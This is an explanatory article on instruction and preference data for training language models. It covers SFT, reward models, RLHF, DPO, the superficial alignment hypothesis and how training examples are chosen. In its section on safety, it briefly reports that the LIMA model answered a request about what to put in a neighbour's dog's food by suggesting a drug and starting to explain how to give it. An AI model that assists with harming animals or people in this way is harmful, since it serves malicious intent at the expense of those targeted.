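# Human Preference Data and Instruction Data for Training Language Models with RLHF and DPO

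## The two kinds of data and the training objectives they feed

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model in two phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. This produces a base model. Post-training covers all later training that shapes how the model responds to requests, and it turns the base model into an assistant.

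Post-training relies largely on two kinds of curated data. Instruction data pairs each prompt with one good response, and the model learns to reproduce that response token by token, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference data pairs each prompt with two responses and records which one a judge thought better. The judge is often a human annotator but can also be another language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train a separate scoring model, then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate scoring model.

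An unfinished sentence can show the difference between a base model and an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models with 405 billion parameters responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3, which had been through post-training, answered the prompt as if it were a question, naming Bush, giving his dates in office and then stopping.

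### From base model to assistant

OpenAI's InstructGPT established the training process that later developers adapted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, the team trained the fine-tuned model to produce higher-scoring responses, using 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

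GPT-3 is obsolete, but developers still use an altered form of its training sequence. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continuing on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, and finishing with a stage on long documents. Post-training began with SFT and DPO, then added a stage that InstructGPT did not have, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Both the reasoning model and the plain chat model went through all three post-training stages. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the whole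 run took about 56 days, including about nine for post-training.

Post-training usually centers on SFT followed by some form of preference training, but the order of stages is a convention. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of several open models, including Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO and then went through a final alignment stage. One experimental line of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

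### Three records on one subject

Suppose the subject is limescale in a kettle. Made-up records of each kind might look like this.

| Record | Prompt | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | None | "...builds up faster in hard-water areas. Some people swear by vinegar, others by lemon juice. 14 comments. Read next: five kettles for small kitchens..." |
| Instruction example | How do I get the limescale out of my kettle? | "Half-fill it with equal parts white vinegar and water, bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour. Pour it out, rinse well, then boil fresh water and throw that away too." |
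| Preference pair: chosen response | How do I get the limescale out of my kettle? | "Boil some vinegar and water in it and leave it for an hour." |
| Preference pair: rejected response | How do I get the limescale out of my kettle? | "Scrub the inside with steel wool until the metal shines." |

Somebody had to supply a whole answer for the instruction example, but the annotator of the preference pair only had to choose between two responses, since both usually come from models. Teaching examples can obscure this difference by using the same answer for both kinds of data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics, does this in an example about an email to a professor about a late assignment, where the polite answer is both the demonstration and the preferred response. In the procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization*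 (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, both responses are samples from the model after SFT, and neither has to be an answer that an expert would have written.

### Learning by imitation

Write $\pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $x_j$ after seeing all the tokens before it, $x_{<j}$. For a text of $m$ tokens, the next-token loss is

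$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

The logarithm is natural, so a token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over the corpus.

For SFT, let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ the response, with tokens $y_1, y_2$ and so on. The loss becomes

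$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ is the average over the instruction dataset. The arithmetic has hardly changed. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the loss now counts only the tokens of the response, with the prompt as context.

Zeng and colleagues point out that minimising this loss amounts to matching the distribution of answers that the experts would give. The loss has no term for bad answers, so the model learns to imitate every response in the dataset. If the kettle answer left out the rinsing, the model would learn to leave it out too.

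### Why people compare

Recognising a good result is often easier than producing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for such tasks, including making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person cannot easily demonstrate a backflip with a body so unlike a human one, but can see which of two attempts comes closer. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds on the average pair. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours like the backflip. The team also found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than absolute scores, and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

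The same reasoning carried over to text. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that a core intuition for why such data works so well is that good answers are easy to tell from bad ones. This intuition holds better for some tasks than others. Anyone can compare two tips about kettles, but comparing two long programs takes a programmer, so NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project required the annotators of its code comparisons to have worked in software engineering.

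The other reason is that many requests have no answer to check against. *Preferences*, a documentation page from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes pairwise feedback as a natural fit for tasks with no simple correctness test that a program could run. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* gives the example of two models' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer one, but there is no answer key. Such requests are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted in 2022, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering. Automatic checking has improved a lot since then, and Olmo 3's last training stage relies on it, but it works only for tasks where somebody can write the check.

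### From comparisons to scores

An annotator's label says which response won and nothing else. Turning labels into a training signal takes a model of how wins come about, and the standard choice is one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the probability of one response beating another is

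$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning (chosen) response, $y_l$ is the losing (rejected) one, $\succ$ means "beats", and $\Delta$ is the gap between their rewards. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts any number into a probability. If the vinegar answer has a reward of 1.2 and the steel-wool answer 0.2, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that the vinegar answer wins about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives one player's chance of beating the other.

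The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

The assumption of a single hidden number is strong. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards fits their preferences. Lambert warns that preferences over complex material can form such cycles and that they drift over time. Annotators also misclick and lose concentration however wide the gap between two rewards is, whereas the formula implies that mistakes vanish once the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

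Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. They usually take a copy of the model after SFT and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

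an average over the preference pairs. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2 the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response. If the annotator chose the second, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

How pairs are grouped during training also affects the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking carry far less information than the same number of pairs drawn from different prompts. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

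### The RLHF objective

With a reward model in hand, the language model goes back into training. It now has the name policy, and a frozen copy of its starting point serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy writes a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

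The outer average runs over prompts and the inner one over the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a response 20 times as likely as the reference model does, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from that response's reward.

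Without the penalty, training would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text unlike the reward model's training data, for which a high score may be meaningless. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty. The other is that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

### The DPO loss

RLHF involves several models and constant sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that they could reach the same objective with one loss on the pairs. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

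$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward responses. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

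The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^{*}$, what remains of each reward is a score that comes from the policy itself:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The bracket is the response's log-probability ratio, the logarithm of how many times as likely the policy makes it as the reference model does. The DPO loss compares the scores of the two responses:

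$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's log-probability ratios in place of the scores. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response (the policy makes it about seven times as likely as the reference model does) and −3 for the rejected one (about a twentieth as likely). The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47.

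Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one would give the same margin and the same loss, although the chosen response would be less likely than it was at the start. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the log-ratios widens, whether or not the chosen response becomes more likely.

Each DPO update weights a pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so the pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round affect its parameters most. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and close to 1 for a pair badly out of order. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found DPO at least as good as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Those models were small, but Olmo 3 has since used DPO at 32 billion parameters.

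In RLHF, the reward model trained on preference labels scores new responses that no annotator saw, so the labels influence training beyond the labeled pairs. Standard DPO learns only from the responses in the preference dataset. In both methods, a pair helps most when its responses resemble what the policy would generate, so practitioners prefer on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained or a closely related one.

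### What "chosen" means

Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only the better of the alternatives shown and is often not the right answer. Even when every response to a prompt is wrong, the model can still learn something from the pair. The chosen kettle answer in the table never mentions rinsing, so anyone who follows it will end up with tea that tastes of vinegar. It was labeled as chosen only because it was better than the steel wool answer.

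The RLHF and DPO losses suit comparative labels because they depend only on differences between responses. Reusing the chosen responses as instruction data causes problems, because SFT trains the model to imitate them whether or not they are good answers. Sometimes there is still a reason to do it. When the SFT model behind a preference dataset was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues trained a substitute on the chosen responses so that the reference model would resemble the source of the pairs. A model trained this way also learns the flaws in those responses.

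"Better" also depends on who judges and what instructions they receive. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same two responses to a risky request could therefore be ranked in opposite orders. The team said that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the team's own contractors and researchers.

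### The public datasets

Most companies keep their preference data private, so open research has relied on a few public datasets. The early ones covered single tasks. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), evaluators picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released with Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), covered general conversation. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), each record holds a prompt, two model responses and a crowdworker's choice of the more helpful or the more harmless one, and Anthropic collected the two kinds of judgment separately. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) places HH-RLHF and the volunteer-made Open Assistant (2023) in a first generation of datasets, in which weak models wrote the responses and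 the labels were only lightly checked. In late 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar used GPT-4 in place of human annotators, while NVIDIA's HelpSteer kept human annotators, trained them more and reviewed their work more closely. HelpSteer2-Preference followed in October 2024 with 9,125 samples and several independent judgments on each, and HelpSteer3-Preference in March 2025 with 40,476 samples across 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English. Wang and colleagues work at NVIDIA, and their account favors their own series, but Lambert, who works elsewhere, also names the HelpSteer sets as the largest recent human preference data released for models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

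## What instruction data does to a model that more raw text does not

Longer pretraining does not reliably turn a base model into an assistant, even though SFT uses the same next-token loss and the web already contains plenty of good answers to questions. In web text, an answer does not always follow a question. The next text may be a second question, a complaint from someone with the same problem or an advertisement, and a base model learns to predict all of these.

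Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe four ways base models respond to a question. The table illustrates them with made-up continuations of "How do I get the limescale out of my kettle?"

| Model | What it does | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Repeats the question | "How do I get the limescale out of my kettle? How do I get the limescale..." |
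| Base | Adds more questions | "How often should I descale it? Does filtered water help?" |
| Base | Adds background | "It's about two years old and we live in a hard-water area." |
| Base | Answers in an unhelpful form | "vinegar, or lemon i think. see also: coffee machines" |
| After SFT | Answers and stops | "Half-fill it with equal parts white vinegar and water, bring it to the boil and leave it for an hour. Pour it out and rinse well." |

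The first four continuations are all fair guesses at what a web page might contain. A simplified formula shows why more web pages would not help much. The prompt $x$ could come from several kinds of document $d$, such as a forum thread, an exam paper or a help page, so the probability of a continuation $y$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, d).$$

Further pretraining improves the model's estimate of both factors. But if only a tenth of the pages that open with such a question go on to answer it properly, a perfect model of the web would answer it properly a tenth of the time. SFT changes the distribution the model is trained to match. Every request in instruction data has an answer, so training moves nearly all the probability onto documents that answer the request.

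### Turn markers and the loss mask

Before SFT, developers choose a chat template, a fixed way of writing a conversation as one sequence of tokens. In the usual arrangement, as Lambert describes it, each message has a role: "system" for background instructions such as the date or a tone of voice, "user" for the person's requests, and "assistant" for the model's replies. Each message starts with a special token and the name of its role, and ends with an end-of-turn token. When somebody uses the finished model, the software writes the request into the template and adds the marker that opens an assistant message. The model then generates text until it produces the end-of-turn token.

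These markers mean little to a base model until it is trained to use them. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) created a new end-of-turn token because the existing end-of-sequence token might carry other meanings from pretraining. The names of the roles seem to matter less. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B and reached the same conclusions.

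To leave the prompt out of the SFT loss, the software runs the model over the whole conversation and applies a mask, a number $m_j$ that is 1 for each token that counts and 0 for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

If every $m_j$ is 1, this is the pretraining loss. The end-of-turn token after the response needs $m_j = 1$. If a developer masks it by mistake, the model is not trained to stop, and it may finish a good answer and then generate the user's next message.

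In a conversation with several turns, developers train the model to produce either only the final assistant message or all of the assistant messages. Lambert lists both as common. Using all of them gets more training out of each conversation but also trains the model to imitate early replies that the user may have had to correct.

Masking the prompt is conventional but sometimes a poor choice. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, tested computing the loss on instructions as well as responses on seven instruction datasets. This helped most when instructions were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. A model trained this way on the LIMA data fitted its training responses less closely than an ordinary SFT model did but predicted responses from another dataset better, which Shi takes as a sign of less overfitting. That makes sense for small datasets,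 since a model can quickly memorise a few hundred short answers and the instructions give it something else to learn.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

SFT also needs far less data than pretraining. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is nearly eight million times that size. If so little text can turn a base model into an assistant, the model must have learned most of what it needed during pretraining.

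Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format, of the many it knows, to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough for that later training, and the team built LIMA to test this prediction.

The LIMA team took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts but kept the answers alike in style. For Stack Exchange, they discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. They then fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the 1,000 examples, with no preference training.

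Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Claude's on 46%, Bard's on 58% and DaVinci003's on 65%. These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so people preferred GPT-4 on the other 57%. The figures don't isolate the effect of the instruction data, because most of these models had different base models. People also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which was trained from the same LLaMA model on 52,000 examples, so that comparison does isolate the effect.

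LIMA's training data contained no conversations of more than one turn, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The team added 30 conversations to the data and trained again from the base model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are hardly enough to teach a model how conversations work, so it had probably learned this in pretraining.

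For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base Llama-2 ranked each token the chat model had chosen. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the facts in the answers mostly came at positions where the two models agreed. Tokens outside the base model's top three were similarly rare for Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only been through SFT.

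These percentages overstate how closely the base model would match the chat model if it wrote alone, though. At every position it was given the chat model's answer up to that point, which kept the text on course. In an answer of 200 tokens, 8% is 16 tokens, and the base model writing alone would probably go off course at the first of them. A single shifted token can also determine the rest of the answer, as when "sorry" turns help into a refusal. The analysis is good evidence that the base model can supply the facts once an answer has been started for it. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that strong base models given a system prompt and three worked examples, without any tuning, matched or beat their tuned versions on the team's own evaluation.

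Hewitt and colleagues went further by training 7-billion-parameter models on LIMA's responses with each request left blank, so nothing in the data connected a request to its answer. They also trained models on one narrow task at a time. A model judge then compared each model's responses with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

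| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without their requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could write a biography when asked. One possible explanation is that base models already match requests to responses but assign every proper response a low probability. To test this, researchers checked whether a base model gave a request's own response a higher probability than a response to some other request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after it. Three hand-written rules were enough to raise the base model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. The rules made ending the text gradually more likely, discouraged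 repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

The ordinary instruction-tuned models in this study were small and tuned on only 1,030 examples, so a 43% win rate against them is little evidence of ability on difficult work. Some developers put instruction examples into pretraining data, which would make these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not intentionally added such examples, and it behaved much like Llama-2.

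### Where more training adds skill

All three studies relied mainly on general requests and on judgments of how good a reply seemed. Lambert objects on these grounds, arguing that a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat benchmarks but that the gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. He adds that Meta would not have trained its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. He also points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a range of reasoning tests, so the training changes much more than format.

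Lambert holds that the base model sets most of the potential and that post-training draws it out, which can take a lot of work. When the Allen Institute for AI changed only the post-training of its small OLMoE model, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. But he expects this view to fit light post-training better than the compute-heavy post-training of frontier models.

Two more recent studies try to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model could gain from changes to its final output layer alone. These changes were enough to make the model safe and remove toxic language, but the modified model still fell short of the fully aligned one on school maths and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

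Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reject that boundary. They see no reason why superficial knowledge should have to sit where one layer can reach it, and they ask instead how much information has to be added to a model before it performs well. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

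$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\},$$

the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, so the definition puts few-example training, small weight changes and clever prompting on one scale. Nobody can compute the true minimum. The team searched for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit.

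Some of the programs were tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly a short paragraph) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is far too little data to teach a model arithmetic, so the base model could evidently already do most of these problems and needed to be shown what was wanted.

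The rest of the curve gives the hypothesis less support. A program hundreds of times longer, at about 151 kilobytes, raised the score only to 78.4%, and even longer programs barely improved on that. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best result from the pretrained checkpoint was 58.4%, and performance levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8%. Some of that gain may come from training problems for the same test, which were included in its post-training data. Still, none of the team's adaptations of the pretrained model came close to that score.

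Much of the dispute is therefore about which part of the curve matters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), who found that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a good deal of fine-tuning, and treated this as evidence against the hypothesis. But performance on a task can improve enormously with the first few hundred bytes and still be far from its peak. A thousand careful examples may be enough to teach a model tone, format and when to stop, but mathematics and code need many more. Tülu 3, which aimed at both, used about a million.

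Safety seems to be partly a matter of format and partly of skill. LIMA's data included 13 examples of how to turn down a harmful request. The model learned the refusal format well enough, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. But recognizing when to refuse is a skill, and the model responded safely to only 6 of the 10 among them that had malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implied. When a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food, LIMA suggested a drug and began to explain how to give it.

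### Choosing instruction examples

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different datasets, varying one property of the data at a time, and had ChatGPT grade the responses from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each set, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than well-written wikiHow articles whose prompts all began with "how to", although the team admits that the two sites differ in other ways. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference. Because all of those examples came from one source, the result gives reason to doubt the value of adding more of the same data, but it leaves open whether new kinds of task would have helped.

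A response that is good to train one base model on may be poor for another. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected several responses to each prompt from different models, discarded those with wrong answers, and kept the one to which the base model assigned the highest probability. They then ran ordinary SFT. The average scores on coding and maths tests were as follows.

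| Responses used for SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| All from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest source | 38.8 | 32.7 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| Most probable under the base model | 41.5 | 36.3 |

Llama performed worse after training on three times as much data than after training on the original dataset, even though the extra responses had passed the same check on their answers. The reason may be that the SFT loss raises the model's score for each training token with a strength proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The push is about ten times stronger for a token at 0.01 than for one at 0.9. If a response is correct but phrased in a way the model would be very unlikely to choose, much of the training changes the model's phrasing, which may make it worse at things it already did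 well.

The extreme version of this would be to train the model on its own samples. Zhang and colleagues advise against that because it can reinforce the model's biases and leave it with nothing new to learn. In their method, other models supply the content, and they use the base model's probabilities to choose among different wordings. Each additional token lowers the probability of the whole response, so the ranking will favour short answers unless it is corrected for length.

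The approach also worked on real post-training data. Zhang and colleagues pooled the Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 datasets, which share many prompts, and used Llama 3.1 8B to choose among about a million existing responses. After fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the model beat the released Tülu 3 SFT model by 3.5% on average, with a third of the data and half as many passes through it.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, select whole examples instead of responses. They begin with a measure of how much an instruction helps a model predict its response:

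$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}.$$

PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A ratio near 1 means that the instruction hardly helps. The method then puts a candidate example in the prompt as a demonstration and measures how far the ratio falls on related but varied requests. It adds the examples that lower the ratio most to the training set, unless they are too similar to one already there.

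Han and Huang trained models on a selected tenth of each dataset and had a model judge compare them with models trained on all of it. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, the model trained on the tenth won more often than it lost, by a margin of 21.5% of prompts. Four other selection methods also beat the full dataset, by margins of 7.6% to 19.8%. This means much of the gain comes from discarding poor examples by any sensible rule.

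In their GSM8K results, training on the selected tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 scored 55.2, compared with 47.5 for the full set. But with WizardLM, a dataset designed to contain harder, multi-step tasks, the full set scored higher, 55.4 to 52.8. Mistral 7B showed the same reversal. Pruning seems safe when most of the examples are easy and repetitive, but it can make the model less capable when the difficult examples provide new practice.

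Han and Huang's data do not support keeping only the hardest examples. In Alpaca-GPT4, 10.1% of the hardest tenth of examples were also in the tenth that helped most with other requests, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Across all examples, the two rankings had a modest positive correlation, 0.39 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 for WizardLM, although the abstract describes the relationship as negative.

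A developer who uses only held-out loss to decide when to stop training could stop too early. As LIMA trained, its loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which normally signals overfitting, but its responses got better. Zhou and colleagues therefore picked the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside. This mismatch between loss and response quality is also a reason for some caution about Shi's argument from held-out loss.

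### What preference training needs from SFT

The model that comes out of SFT usually becomes the reference model, and the ideal policy for both RLHF and DPO only tilts its probabilities. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to one prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, the exponential is about 22,000. Suppose $a$ is a helpful answer and $b$ is a piece of web chatter that is a million times more likely under the reference model. The chatter will still be about 45 times as likely as the answer under the ideal policy. If SFT has already reduced the reference model's ratio from a million to ten, the same reward gap makes the answer 2,200 times as likely as the chatter. A developer could lower $\beta$ instead, but that would weaken the KL penalty.

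SFT also makes preference comparisons worth paying for. If one in ten of a base model's samples answers the question, both samples in a pair will answer it only 1% of the time. In 18% of pairs only one will, and in the other 81% neither will. Most of the annotation budget would then go on teaching the model to answer, which LIMA did with a thousand examples. Annotators can compare accuracy, tone or completeness only when both responses are real attempts to answer. Lambert goes further and says that most of the process, from collecting preferences to RLHF itself, cannot work unless the model has a basic ability to follow instructions.

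DPO also handles unlikely responses poorly, because its log-probability ratios don't reflect how likely a response was to begin with. If a model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. At 0.25 per token, it is about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Making either response ten times as likely adds the same 2.3 to its log-probability ratio, so DPO counts both increases equally, but the model will still never write the second response. The loss can therefore fall while users notice no difference. SFT on similar material makes such responses likely enough for the model to produce.

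Zhang and colleagues based their method for choosing SFT responses on the use of on-policy data in preference training. But SFT can also use an excellent answer that the model would seldom have produced, provided it is not too different from what the model usually writes, because the loss directly raises that answer's probability.

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks can work without SFT, as it did in the experimental line of Olmo 3. A checker that grades only the final answer doesn't penalize a messy response, so a base model can learn from its rare correct attempts. Developers may still use SFT, though. According to Lambert, DeepSeek began training its R1 reasoning model with more than 100,000 heavily filtered samples from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, before moving on to large-scale reinforcement learning.

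SFT does not have to be perfect, because later stages can recover from some noise in the instruction data, as Lambert notes. He advises developers to improve the whole sequence instead of perfecting each stage separately. If two instruction datasets give similar results straight after SFT, the better test is to run preference training on both and compare the final models.

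## Instruction examples in pretraining, and raw text in post-training

Developers now often include instruction examples in the last part of pretraining, so a base model may not have seen only raw text, as the comparisons so far have assumed. Some developers also continue training on raw text during post-training. Both practices affect the finished assistant, and the first also changes what a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version measures.

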